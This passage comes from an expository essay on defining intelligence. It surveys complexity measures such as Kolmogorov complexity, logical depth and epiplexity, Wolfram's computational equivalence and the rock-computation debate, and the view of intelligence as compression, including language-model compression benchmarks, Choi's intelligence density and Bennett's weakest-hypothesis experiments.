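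A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a score by watts leaves out how long a task takes. If two computers draw the same power and give equally good answers, but one takes an hour and the other a minute, they get the same score per watt. The faster one would score 60 times higher per joule.

Replacing accuracy in the numerator with a more exact physical or mathematical quantity does not by itself make the ratio a measure of intelligence. Such a quantity could be the number of bits a system has learned about its surroundings, or the range of outcomes it can bring about, and neither would depend on a set of exam questions. But a camera can store billions of bits about a room without understanding any of them, and a stick of dynamite can greatly change the room without being intelligent.

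### Efficient at what?

Each of these ratios depends on another definition for its idea of success. The numerator is optimisation power for Yudkowsky, the achievement of goals for Goertzel, accuracy on a test in *Intelligence per Watt*, and how far a system has to go beyond its training for Chollet. Efficiency without such an idea of success can't be the same thing as intelligence, because it applies equally well to light bulbs.

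Efficiency still belongs in the definition, because something has to distinguish insight from a long series of guesses. One reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* thought its place there was quite small, arguing that something is a resource only if using it for one goal makes it unavailable for another. An agent pursuing everything it ultimately wants therefore has no other goal to save resources for. That is true, but such an agent can still use its resources badly. If someone wants only to cure a disease and spends a fortune on useless experiments, the fault is that the same money could have produced a cure.

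So comparing the results that different systems get from the same resources is more useful than comparing their ratios of results to resources used. When resources are fixed, the more successful system is also the more efficient one, and a system that uses few resources gets no credit for problems it can't solve. Legg and Hutter's measure could work this way if each environment came with limits on time, memory and energy. Whoever designs the test would have to choose these limits as well as the weights. A lookup table too large for the allowed memory would then fail, however good its answers were.

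## What complexity means, and whether complex systems are intelligent

A measure of efficiency gives a system a lower score for having more parts, other things being equal. Many people have the opposite intuition, that a system with more parts and more intricate behaviour is closer to a mind. Testing that intuition requires a measure of complexity, and researchers have proposed dozens. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 249*, a rough record of a podcast interview, the physicist Seth Lloyd once spent a month in the basement of an MIT library looking them up. He gave a talk called "31 Measures of Complexity", after an ice cream company's 31 flavours, and thought the true number was higher.

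Lloyd grouped the measures under three questions, which *Three Perspectives on Complexity* (2016) lists: how hard the thing is to describe, how hard it is to create, and how organised it is. *Complex systems* (2016), a survey by physicists, puts Kolmogorov complexity under description, logical depth under creation and effective complexity under organisation. The answers can differ for a single object. A page of random digits, for example, is hard to describe in full but easy to create, and it has no organisation.

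A stand-in for intelligence should at least rank a human brain above a long string of coin tosses, a perfect crystal, a gas in a sealed box and a fractal, since only the brain is intelligent. A fractal is a pattern whose parts resemble the whole. A simple example is the string 0110100110010110…, which starts with 0 and grows by repeatedly adding a copy of itself with every digit flipped (0, 01, 0110, 01101001 and so on).

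### How hard a thing is to describe

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, is low for the crystal and the fractal and as high as possible for the coin tosses. It is enormous for the gas. Lloyd guesses that recording how every molecule in a room is moving would take roughly 10³⁰ bits. A brain with the same number of atoms would have lower Kolmogorov complexity, because atoms packed into tissue are less free to move.

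In *Complexity in the Universe*, the physicist Charles Bennett explains why organised things score lower on this measure than random strings of the same length. Their parts have to work together, which rules out most arrangements, so they contain less information. Most of the information they do contain reflects accidents. Proteins that seem to do the same job in different species differ by several per cent, so other versions could just as well have evolved. Such accidents lengthen the description of a genome without making the organism work any better.

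Kolmogorov complexity can also be higher for a part than for the whole. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines a computer with unlimited memory that runs the laws of physics from the Big Bang onwards, through every region of space and every quantum branch. If those laws fit into 500 bits, the entire universe, with every brain and library in it, has a complexity of about 500 bits. Earth alone has a much higher complexity, because a program that prints only Earth must also specify where Earth is. In a universe that large, specifying its location might take about as many bits as listing the positions of Earth's atoms.

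The same thing happens with strings. A very short program can print all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of a thousand binary digits, but a program that prints only one typical string from that list needs about a thousand bits. Yudkowsky's figure of 500 bits is a guess and assumes that the universe began in a simple state, but his conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number. When people call something complex, they usually picture many working parts, and a universe has all the working parts of its planets. Kolmogorov complexity instead measures the length of the shortest program that produces the thing.

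### How hard a thing is to create

Bennett proposed looking at the running time of short programs instead of their length. An object's logical depth is, roughly, the running time of the shortest program that produces it. He regards the shortest program as the most plausible explanation of the object, so the program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history.

A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly. A string of coin tosses is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the whole string and copies it out. The second million digits of pi look as random as coin tosses, but a short program can compute them. No known short program does this quickly, so the digits are probably deep, although Bennett notes that this is unproven.

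The exact definition also covers programs slightly longer than the shortest one. As Bennett restated it in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), an object is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than *d* steps could be shortened by at least *s* bits. Those *s* bits are the ad hoc assumptions needed to claim that the object arose quickly. At 20 bits, a quick origin is about as believable as tossing twenty tails in a row with a fair coin.

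By this standard a fossil is deep, because it is hard to explain except as a product of long evolution. An old rock usually isn't deep, even if its isotopes show its great age, because its history was uneventful and a computer can reproduce it in a few steps. Lloyd and his supervisor Heinz Pagels developed a physical counterpart, thermodynamic depth, which measures the energy that the actual process used up. Bennett thought a rock formed from lava would score high on that measure and low on his own.

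Logical depth obeys a "slow growth law": a fast process is unlikely to turn a shallow object into a deep one. Bennett illustrates this with a flask of sterile nutrient. Adding a single bacterium immediately makes the contents much deeper, but they become only slightly deeper as it multiplies into billions, because copying is quick. Depth can also disappear. A system that runs for long enough may lose the traces of its history, as the sun's turbulence probably wipes out the positions of old sunspots.

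Logical depth ranks the five test objects fairly well. The crystal and the gas are shallow, and so is the fractal, because doubling a string is fast. The brain is deep, since it carries traces of evolution and of everything its owner has learned.

But many deep things have no intelligence. Bennett chose to measure structure rather than function because he wanted to count a dead body, a book or a fossil as complex. He once picked up the pull-tab of a beer can outside a hotel and said that it probably made the ground there nearly as deep as the civilisation that brewed the beer. He also said that bacteria that had just died were probably still pretty deep. A brain is almost as deep a minute after death as it was a minute before, but it can no longer solve anything. So depth is not sufficient for intelligence, and the two can't be identical.

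Bennett defined a related property that comes somewhat closer to intelligence, because it concerns what an object is useful for. He calls an object "wise" if it is deep and makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects easy to compute. An example would be a table of answers to a whole class of hard puzzles. But someone still has to look up the answers, and the table is useless for puzzles outside that class.

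### How organised a thing is

Organisation seems to involve relations between parts, so Bennett considered measuring it by how much information distant parts share. He estimates that two cells from opposite ends of an animal share at least a hundred million bits, because both contain the same genome with the same accidents. Distant parts of a crystal share only a few bits, mainly about the crystal's orientation. He rejected the measure because anyone can create a great deal of shared information in a second by smashing a piece of glass, whose broken faces match in all their random detail.

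Effective complexity is a more promising candidate. Lloyd and Murray Gell-Mann, who developed it, describe it as the length of a highly compressed description of an entity's regularities, leaving out whatever is random or incidental. The difficulty is separating the regularities from the rest.

*Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) gives an exact definition of effective complexity. An explanation of a string is a probability distribution from which the string could have come. The distribution's entropy measures how much the explanation leaves to chance. An explanation is good if the string is a typical outcome of it and if the number of bits needed to state it, plus its entropy, is little more than the string's Kolmogorov complexity. The string's effective complexity is the number of bits needed to state the simplest good explanation.

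One explanation for a string of a thousand coin tosses is that it had to be exactly this string, which takes 1,000 bits to state and leaves nothing to chance. Another is that someone tossed a fair coin a thousand times, which might take 30 bits to state and leaves 1,000 bits to chance. If a difference of 30 bits in the totals is acceptable, both explanations are good, and the string's effective complexity is the length of the far simpler second one, about 30 bits. A string of "01" repeated five hundred times also has low effective complexity, because a few bits specify it completely. Ay and colleagues prove that random strings are always simple in this sense, and that some other strings have an effective complexity close to their full length.

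For the air in a room, Lloyd would count the proportions of the gases, the temperature, the pressure and the ways the molecules react. He guesses this comes to tens of thousands of bits, perhaps a hundred thousand. He puts a gut bacterium at many billions of bits, mostly for its DNA. That figure is probably much too high, since the genome of *E. coli* has fewer than six million letters, at two bits each. But even ten million bits would put the bacterium far above the air.

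Lloyd also said on The Jim Rutt Show that one can separate regularity from accident only after saying what matters. For a bacterium in his gut, he would count whatever it needs to feed and reproduce, and ignore how its molecules wobble. An ecologist and a biochemist would draw the line in different places and get different values for its effective complexity. This is a serious problem for defining intelligence as effective complexity, because to measure a brain, one would first have to decide which of its features matter, and the natural choice would be the ones that help it think.

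As Lloyd explains it, James Crutchfield and Karl Young's statistical complexity of a sequence is the size of the simplest machine that produces sequences with the same statistics, to a chosen accuracy. The machine moves between internal states and prints a symbol at each move. For example, a machine that cycles through three states and prints A, B and A produces ABAABAABA and so on.

A fair coin needs only one state, because no earlier toss affects the next one. A crystal, read atom by atom, needs one state for each place in its repeating unit. The fractal string involves no chance and never settles into repetition, but a finite machine without chance must eventually repeat itself. Reproducing the string more exactly therefore takes more states, without limit, even though a one-line program can print it. For a brain, the number of states would depend on what someone chose to record, such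 as the activity of one neuron or of a whole region.

A simple formula can give low scores to both order and noise without measuring organisation. *A Statistical Measure of Complexity* proposes another measure, designed to give both a perfect crystal and an ideal gas a score of zero. It multiplies a system's entropy by how far the probabilities of its states are from being equal. The crystal scores zero because it has no entropy, and the gas scores zero because all its states are equally likely. But a coin that lands heads nine times in ten scores above zero, because it has some entropy and unequal probabilities, even though nobody would call it organised.

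### What a limited observer can learn

The most recent of these measures takes the observer's computing power into account. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that older theories of information go wrong because they assume this power is unlimited. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from the rules alone. The rules and the learning method are both short, so by Kolmogorov's standard the trained program contains almost no information, even though it is large and plays better than any person.

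Epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, is the amount of structure that an observer with limited time can extract from data. Finzi and colleagues consider every program that finishes within a given number of steps and assigns probabilities to the possible data. They choose the program that minimises its own length plus the average number of bits still needed to specify the data. That program's length is the epiplexity, and the average number of remaining bits is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data looks random to that observer.

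Suppose the data consist of 10,000 bits. A 50-bit program that treats every bit as a coin toss leaves all 10,000 unexplained, for a total of 10,050. A 1,000-bit program that encodes some common patterns leaves 6,000, for a total of 7,000. A 3,000-bit program that also encodes the rare ones leaves 5,000, for a total of 8,000. If no other program gives a lower total, the epiplexity is 1,000 bits, the length of the second program. If the observer then has enough time to run a slow 200-bit program that computes the data exactly, the total and the epiplexity both fall to 200 bits.

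More computing power can therefore reduce the structure left to learn. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules and produce shapes that travel and collide. An observer with unlimited time can apply the rules to every cell. An observer with limited time does better to learn the kinds of shape and how they behave, which takes a longer program than the rules. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, similarly notes that the epiplexity of simulated prices can collapse when a learner is given the simulator's source code, even though the prices are the same.

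Coin tosses and the output of a good pseudorandom generator both have almost no epiplexity. Such a generator is a short program whose digits no fast test can distinguish from chance. Kolmogorov complexity is typically high for coin tosses but low for the generator's output, because the program and its starting number are a short description of it. Finzi and colleagues can't calculate epiplexity exactly for real data, so they estimate it by training a neural network and adding up how much worse its predictions were during training than at the end. They also prove that high-epiplexity data exist, but the proof guarantees only that epiplexity can grow with the logarithm of the data's size.

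Below, the entries for the brain are judgements, since nobody has calculated any of these quantities for one.

| Object | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Effective complexity | Statistical complexity | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | Highest for their length | Low | Low | Lowest | Low |
| Perfect crystal | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Gas in a box | Very high | Low | Low | Low | Low |
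| Fractal string | Low | Low | Low | Unlimited | Low |
| Brain | High, mostly from random detail | High | High | Probably high | Probably high |

Logical depth, effective complexity and epiplexity all rank the brain first, which helps explain why people associate complexity with minds. They also give high scores to things that can't do anything. For example, a photograph of an animal has more epiplexity than a screen of static, but only something that learns from the photograph could be intelligent.

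### Wolfram's case for equivalence

Someone who thinks complexity is intelligence could answer that a fossil and a photograph are the wrong things to test, because they don't do anything. Perhaps only the complexity of a system's behaviour counts. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, has made the strongest argument of this kind.

Very simple systems can behave in complicated ways. In a cellular automaton called Rule 110, each cell in a row is black or white, and all the cells update together at each step. A black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black. These two rules alone produce patterns intricate enough to run any computer program, so computer scientists call the system universal. Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram, proved this by showing how to write a program into the starting row.

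Wolfram generalised from examples like this in his 2002 Principle of Computational Equivalence. It holds that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are computations of equivalent sophistication. Neither a storm nor a brain is obviously simple, so if the principle is true, their computations are equally sophisticated, and weather and minds do not differ in kind.

In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram argues that the abilities usually thought special to minds, such as learning, have counterparts in other systems. Water that carves a channel into rock leaves a lasting record that affects its later flow, which he regards as a kind of memory. Fluid that moves around an obstacle in the way that wastes least energy has in some sense adapted to it. Even handling abstractions is common, since one can view features of any computation as abstract representations of its input. He guesses that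 no general definition of intelligence is possible, and that any workable definition will depend on "rather specific details of human intelligence".

### Testing the premises

Wolfram's argument requires almost all systems with complicated behaviour to be universal. He had many examples, and Bennett lists others from physics, including a single particle bouncing around in a suitably shaped box. One can start that particle so that it will enter a certain region only if White has a winning strategy in chess, or only if the millionth digit of pi is 7. However, a few dozen examples don't establish a claim about almost all systems. Mathematicians have also known since the 1950s that some problems are too hard for any program to solve but easier than the hardest problem a universal machine raises. Wolfram's principle allows for exceptions, so he can reply that such cases are artificial.

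Noise is a more practical difficulty. Bennett points out that a system at thermal equilibrium, such as a gas left alone in a box, loses the information about its starting state. Nobody can program it by choosing that state, so it can't be universal, even though its molecules move in complicated ways. This objection doesn't apply to the weather, because sunlight keeps it away from equilibrium, but it's unclear whether a real storm could preserve a program for long enough to run it.

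Even if the premise about universality is true, it doesn't follow that universal systems are equally intelligent. A universal system can compute anything computable, given the right starting state and enough time and memory. Two identical laptops are both universal, apart from their limited memory. If one runs an excellent chess program and the other has nothing installed, they are equally sophisticated by Wolfram's standard, but only the first can win a game of chess. On Legg and Hutter's scale, programs for the same universal machine range from nearly the lowest possible score to nearly the highest.

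Bennett rejected universality as a measure of complexity for a similar reason, though he wasn't answering Wolfram. Universality doesn't distinguish a system that is capable of complex behaviour from one in which that behaviour has already happened. For example, the weather might be able to play chess if someone could arrange every molecule of air correctly beforehand, but without that arrangement a hurricane doesn't play chess.

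Wolfram's examples of learning and adaptation are weaker still. A river's bed keeps a record of its past, but if someone builds a dam across the river, the water rises until it flows round or over it, as water does everywhere. Unlike the river, a rat that can't reach its food will try several methods to find out which one works. The difference may be one of degree, but it is large, and a test that varied the goal and the obstacles would detect it without any reference to human beings.

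His guess about definitions is harder to dismiss. Legg and Hutter's formula looks like the general definition he thought impossible, but its rankings depend on the reference machine, so someone has to decide which environments matter most. Still, that decision can be based on the physical world, which humans share with octopuses and robots, instead of on human psychology.

### Rocks and waterfalls

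Comparing weather with brains raises the question of what it takes for a physical thing to carry out a computation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that an ordinary object such as a rock carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. The philosopher John Searle claimed in the 1990s that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall must match the program's structure. Both wanted to show that running the right program can't be what makes something a mind, and neither believed that rocks think.

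Putnam's construction relies on the fact that a rock is never in precisely the same state twice, because its temperature and surroundings keep changing. Suppose the rock's states at four successive moments are *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and *s*₄, and a machine goes through the states A, B, A, B. We can define "A" as "*s*₁ or *s*₃" and "B" as "*s*₂ or *s*₄". Under this labelling, the rock has gone through A, B, A, B, so it has run the machine. The same method works for longer sequences.

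If Putnam is right, Wolfram's principle is true but trivial, because a rock is then the equal of a brain as well. David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the labelling covers only what actually happened. A chess program has a reply ready for every move its opponent might make, including the ones the opponent doesn't make. To run the program, a rock would have to be able to go through the right states if the opponent had moved differently, and Putnam's labels don't ensure that. Chalmers found that a rock with a clock and a dial would still pass this test for very simple machines. So he also required the system to have separate parts that correspond to the separate parts of the program's state and affect one another as the program specifies.

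In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considers how much computation the labelling takes. His example is a waterfall that supposedly plays chess. Someone encodes the position on the board as a starting state of the water, lets it fall, and decodes the result as a move. For the move to be good, the person has to work out a good move first and build it into the code. Aaronson therefore suggests comparing the whole procedure with one that leaves out the waterfall. If the second procedure finds equally good moves with about the same effort, then the moves came from the encoding and the waterfall contributed nothing.

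Rule 110 passes Aaronson's test. A fixed and fairly quick procedure can translate any program into a starting row without running the program, so the cells themselves carry out the computation. Ordinary weather has no such translation into chess or anything else that a brain does. Chalmers and Aaronson thus keep Wolfram's principle from being trivial, but they also make it harder to apply to storms, because a system that could run a mind's program if someone set it up correctly is not already running it.

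### What survives

Wolfram is still right that complexity is poor evidence that a system is intelligent, or even that something intelligent made it. He observes that human artefacts tend to look simpler than natural things, though some natural things, such as crystals and bubbles, look simple too. He thinks this is because people need to foresee what their creations will do. An archaeologist who finds a straight wall in a jungle suspects a builder because the wall is so much simpler than everything around it.

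His idea of computational irreducibility also survives. For many systems, following them step by step may be nearly the quickest way to find out what they will do. If the weather is like this, its complexity will limit even a very intelligent forecaster.

The principle may also be right that brains have no computational power that other matter lacks. But then complexity of this kind can't be intelligence, because storms, brains and Rule 110 would all have the same amount of it, and they differ enormously in what they can achieve.

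## Intelligence as compression

A page of numbers that begins 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 looks complicated until someone notices that it lists the squares. A one-line rule can then replace the page and also generate the numbers that come next. For some researchers, intelligence is the ability to find such short descriptions of complicated data, and so is nearly the opposite of complexity.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, reports a prevailing view that effective compression can give rise to intelligence. The idea is older than these models. According to *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), in 1948 Claude Shannon connected prediction with coding, in 1999 Matthew Mahoney proposed text compression as a test of machine intelligence, and in 2006 Marcus Hutter set up a prize for compressing Wikipedia.

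### Why prediction and compression are equivalent

An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for an event that a predictor gives probability *p*. Suppose a forecaster gives sun a probability of 7/8 every day. A sunny day then takes 0.19 bits to record and a rainy day takes 3. If it rains on only one of eight days, the whole record takes 7 × 0.19 + 3, or about 4.35 bits. Using one binary digit per day would take 8 bits.

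Nobody can send 0.19 of a bit, so arithmetic coding encodes the whole record at once. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and narrows it each day, keeping the lower 7/8 of the current interval if the day was sunny and the upper 1/8 if it rained.

| Day | Weather | Cost in bits | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sun | 0.19 | 0 to 0.875 |
| 2 | Sun | 0.19 | 0 to 0.766 |
| 3 | Sun | 0.19 | 0 to 0.670 |
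| 4 | Rain | 3.00 | 0.586 to 0.670 |
| 5 to 8 | Sun | 0.77 | 0.586 to 0.635 |

The width of the last interval, 0.049, is the probability the forecaster gave to the whole record. The sender needs binary digits that identify a place inside it. Starting with the range from 0 to 1, each digit picks the lower half (0) or the upper half (1) of what remains. The digits 10011 lead to the stretch from 0.594 to 0.625, which lies inside the interval, so five digits are enough. A receiver who has the same forecaster and knows that there were eight days can repeat the steps and recover the weather exactly. The rounding adds less than two bits in total, however long the record is.

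A bad forecaster who gave sun a probability of only 1/8 would need about 21 bits to encode the same eight days, more than it would take with no forecaster at all.

Compressed lengths can also be converted into probabilities. If adding "sun" to a record makes the compressed file one bit longer and adding "rain" makes it three bits longer, the compressor in effect assigns sun four times the probability of rain, or 80% against 20%. Engineers train language models to minimise the same sum of −log₂ *p* over the tokens (words or fragments of words) in a text, so they are training the models to compress text.

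### Solomonoff's predictor

In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that combines every predictor a computer could run. It gives each one a starting weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), where *ℓ* is the length of its program in bits, and multiplies that weight by the probability the predictor assigned to the data so far.

Suppose there were only three predictors and the data are 0101010101. The lengths are invented.

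- "Every digit is a coin toss" takes 3 bits, so it starts with a weight of 1/8. It gives the ten digits a probability of 1/1,024, which leaves it with 1/8,192.
- "The digits alternate, starting with 0" takes 10 bits and starts with 1/1,024. It predicted every digit, so it keeps that weight.
- "The digits alternate ten times and are all 1 after that" takes 20 bits. It also predicted every digit, but it has a weight of only about one in a million.

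The second predictor now has eight times the weight of the first and about a thousand times that of the third, so the mixture gives a 94% probability that the next digit is 0. After five digits, the coin-toss predictor still had the most weight.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains why this mixture is so strong. The mixture assigns any data at least 2^(−*ℓ*) times the probability that a given predictor assigns, so it needs at most *ℓ* more bits than that predictor to encode the data, however long the data are. In the example, it needs at most ten more bits than the alternating rule. The full version includes every computable predictor, so no program can calculate it.

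A more practical relative, the minimum description length principle, picks the single hypothesis that gives the shortest total message. This is much like the rule Yudkowsky used to decide when to assume a goal. According to *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, the ideal form of the principle agrees with reasoning from Solomonoff's weights as long as the data look like a typical product of the chosen hypothesis.

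### Language models as compressors

Delétang and colleagues tested several language models as compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech. The largest was Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, trained mainly on text. In the results below, the language models were limited to 2,048 bytes at a time, while the ordinary compression programs gzip and LZMA2 could use much longer stretches. Each figure is the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

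| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with the model's own size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Small model trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla also beat PNG, an image format that shrank the same pictures to 58.5% of their original size, and FLAC, an audio format that reached 30.3% at best. The paper's abstract lists Chinchilla's results as 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, which are better than the figures in the paper's table. As expected, Chinchilla did not shrink random data.

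A text model can compress photographs. Delétang and colleagues attribute this to its ability to pick up the statistics of new data as it reads, without further training. By contrast, a small model with 3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia, made images more than twice as large.

The last column includes the size of the model. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so sending it along with the text would mean sending about 140 times as much as the text itself. With enough data, the model would add a negligible amount per byte. Sender and receiver can also avoid sending the model by each training an identical one as the data arrive, in which case only the short training program counts. *Know Your Limits* (2025) reports that compressors based on the transformer, the usual design of a language model, need about 0.85 bits per byte of Wikipedia text when trained on modest hardware, against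 2.58 for gzip.

Whether a measure of compression includes the model's own size affects what it shows about intelligence. A measure that leaves the size out shows how well the model predicts, using whatever it has stored. Compression in Solomonoff's sense includes the size, so it measures how compactly the model stores information.

### Compression and test scores

A model that compresses well could still be poor at everything else, so Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, tested 31 public language models on both compression and other tasks. They collected recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers that the models were unlikely to have seen, about 100 million characters or more of each. They then measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress this material and compared that with its average score on 12 benchmarks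 of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

The correlation was −0.93, negative because models with higher scores needed fewer bits. A straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. The relation held across models of different sizes and designs, and for most individual benchmarks.

The correlation between compression and test scores was clearly weaker when the text did not match the skill, for example when compression of computer code was used to predict general knowledge. Huang and colleagues also left the three Qwen models out of the fit for mathematics, because these had probably seen test material in training and scored higher than their compression predicted. The exclusion is reasonable, but the reason for it implies that a model can raise its score without compressing better.

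Huang and colleagues call the relation a universal principle, which is too strong, because they measured the correlation only across 31 systems that all learned by predicting text. A person would probably be worse than most of these systems at giving exact probabilities for the next word but could still answer many of the questions.

Later work suggests the relation is less simple. In the preprint *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found no clear correlation when they tested newer coding models on the original coding test. They then built a broader test, with several programming languages and four kinds of task, and gave each model a little extra training so that badly formatted answers would not hide its ability. On this test, they found a correlation of −0.956 between the bits a model needed and the logarithm of its score. On this curve,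 the same saving in bits multiplies the score by the same factor, so it adds more points for models that are already good. They report a typical error of 0.057 for the curve and 0.115 for a straight line. These errors seem to be in different units, one in logarithms of scores and the other in scores, so the curve's advantage is less certain than it looks.

The second stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems, is harder for the compression view to explain. Developers add this stage because it makes models more useful, but *Information Capacity* (2025) found that it makes them worse at compressing ordinary text, especially the latest ones. Huang and colleagues had avoided the problem by testing models only before this stage. A defender could answer that the finished model has become better at predicting good answers, a different kind of text.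 That may be right, but someone then has to decide which answers are good before compression can be used as a measure.

Averages can also hide differences in reasoning. *Capability-Guided Compression* (2026), which is about shrinking models to save memory, compared two shrunken versions that differed substantially in reasoning, although their perplexity, a measure of average prediction error, differed by only 0.30 points. A word such as "not" may add few bits to a long text but reverse the conclusion of an argument.

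### Right answers without compact knowledge

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses using a lookup table, with a sensible answer to every possible conversation up to some fixed length. A judge who read only the answers would take the machine for an intelligent person.

The physicist Kang-Sin Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, estimates the size of such a table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible conversations of 100 words. At about 1,300 bits for each reply, the table needs roughly 10⁴⁰³ bits, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody could build the machine, but the thought experiment shows that a system could have all the right answers without compact knowledge, although the two usually go together. The table stores "seven times eight" and "eight times seven" in separate rows, and neither row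 is used to work out the other.

Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't penalise such a table. Someone who defines intelligence as compression can say why it isn't intelligent.

### Choi's intelligence density

Choi's paper, an April 2026 preprint without peer review, tries to turn this difference into a number. The intelligence density of a system *S* is

I(*S*) = log₂ N(*S*) ÷ C(*S*),

where C(*S*) is the length in bits of the program and data that make up the system, and N(*S*) is the number of independent outputs it can produce for different inputs. Two outputs are independent if having one of them hardly shortens the description of the other. A river has almost no independent outputs, because it flows downhill whatever happens.

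A table of single-digit products has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, or about 700 bits. A table up to 100 × 100 has 10,000 entries and takes up about 70,000 bits at the same rate. Long multiplication requires only the small table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying, or about 800 bits, and it works for numbers of any length.

| System | log₂ N | Length in bits | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-digit table | 6.6 | 700 | 0.0095 |
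| 100 × 100 table | 13.3 | 70,000 | 0.0002 |
| School method, 2-digit numbers | 13.3 | 800 | 0.017 |
| School method, 1,000-digit numbers | 6,644 | 800 | 8.3 |

(Choi gives 0.00005 for the larger table, apparently by using a different logarithm.) A table's density falls as the table grows, while the density of the school method rises without limit because its length stays fixed as the problems get longer. Choi says that a system whose density rises in this way "knows" its domain, and that a system that needs a new entry for each answer only memorises.

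A circuit that adds numbers of a fixed width falls between them. Its hardware grows in proportion to the width, *n* binary digits. If each digit takes 10 bits to describe, the circuit's description is 10*n* bits long. There are 2^(2*n*) pairs of inputs, so log₂ N is about 2*n* and the density is 0.2 at every width. By Choi's definition, the circuit computes sums but does not know addition.

The definition usefully separates complexity from intelligence. Multiplication needs a longer program than addition, but Choi doesn't consider it more intelligent just because its program is longer.

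The result depends heavily on what counts as part of the system. Choi leaves the scratch paper out of C, since otherwise the school method would also grow with the problem. One part of the paper also leaves out the repetition of the steps, while another includes whatever drives it. If neither the repetition nor the paper counts, a one-digit adder can add numbers of any length, as long as someone feeds it the digits and the carries. The adder would then know addition, although the wider circuit would not.

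C must also be the length of the system as it stands, not the length of the shortest program that could produce it (its Kolmogorov complexity). A very short program can print the whole 100 × 100 table, so with Kolmogorov complexity in the denominator, the table would no longer be penalised for its length.

### A program that copies its input

The simplest test of the definition is a program that prints whatever it receives. Suppose the program is 20 bits long. It gives a different output for each of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs of a thousand decimal digits, and most pairs of these outputs are unrelated, so they pass the independence test. The density is 3,322 (the base-2 logarithm of 10¹⁰⁰⁰) divided by 20, or about 166, and it grows without limit as the inputs get longer. By this definition the program "knows" its domain, and at this input length its density is twenty times that of long multiplication.

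Choi doesn't discuss copying, but he considers two similar cases. The independence condition excludes a pseudorandom generator, whose outputs follow from one another, but not a truly random source. Choi admits this and says that correctness has to be used to judge whether such a system is directed at any task. But the formula contains no term for correctness, and adding one would not exclude the copier, because a perfect copy is the correct answer when the task is copying.

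Choi's definition covers the copier. Counting only the information in an output that was not already in the input would exclude it, but would also exclude multiplication, since the product follows from the two numbers and a short program. A repair based on description length alone would have the same problem. Copying and multiplying differ in how much work it takes to get from input to output, which a program's length doesn't measure. Choi could accept that the copier knows copying and nothing else, but the definition would then need a separate judgement about which domains matter, much as universal intelligence needs weights for its environments.

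### The weakest hypothesis against the shortest

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett (not the Charles Bennett of logical depth) disputes compression even as an account of learning. In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), he argues that among the hypotheses that give the right answers so far, a learner should choose the one that rules out the least. He calls such a hypothesis weak and sums up his advice as "Explanations should be no more specific than necessary." A short statement can be very specific. For example, "all things are blue crabs" has five words and excludes almost everything.

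Bennett's formal example has six possible states and two hypotheses that fit the known cases. The first hypothesis has one condition and permits two of the six states, while the second has two conditions and permits four. Minimum description length favours the first, but Bennett's formula, which assumes that all tasks are equally likely, gives the first a 1/8 chance of carrying over to a wider task and the second a 1/2 chance.

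He then compared the two rules on binary arithmetic. Each problem was an 8-digit string, with 4 digits for two small numbers and 4 for their sum or product, so there were 16 strings. A program was given some of the 16 and found both the weakest and the shortest logical formula that fitted them. A trial counted as a success only if the formula reproduced all 16.

| Strings seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
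|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

Bennett reports that weak hypotheses generalised at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of short ones. The factor of 5 comes from comparing rates of 5% and 1%, where a few trials make a large difference, so the gap at 14 strings is better evidence.

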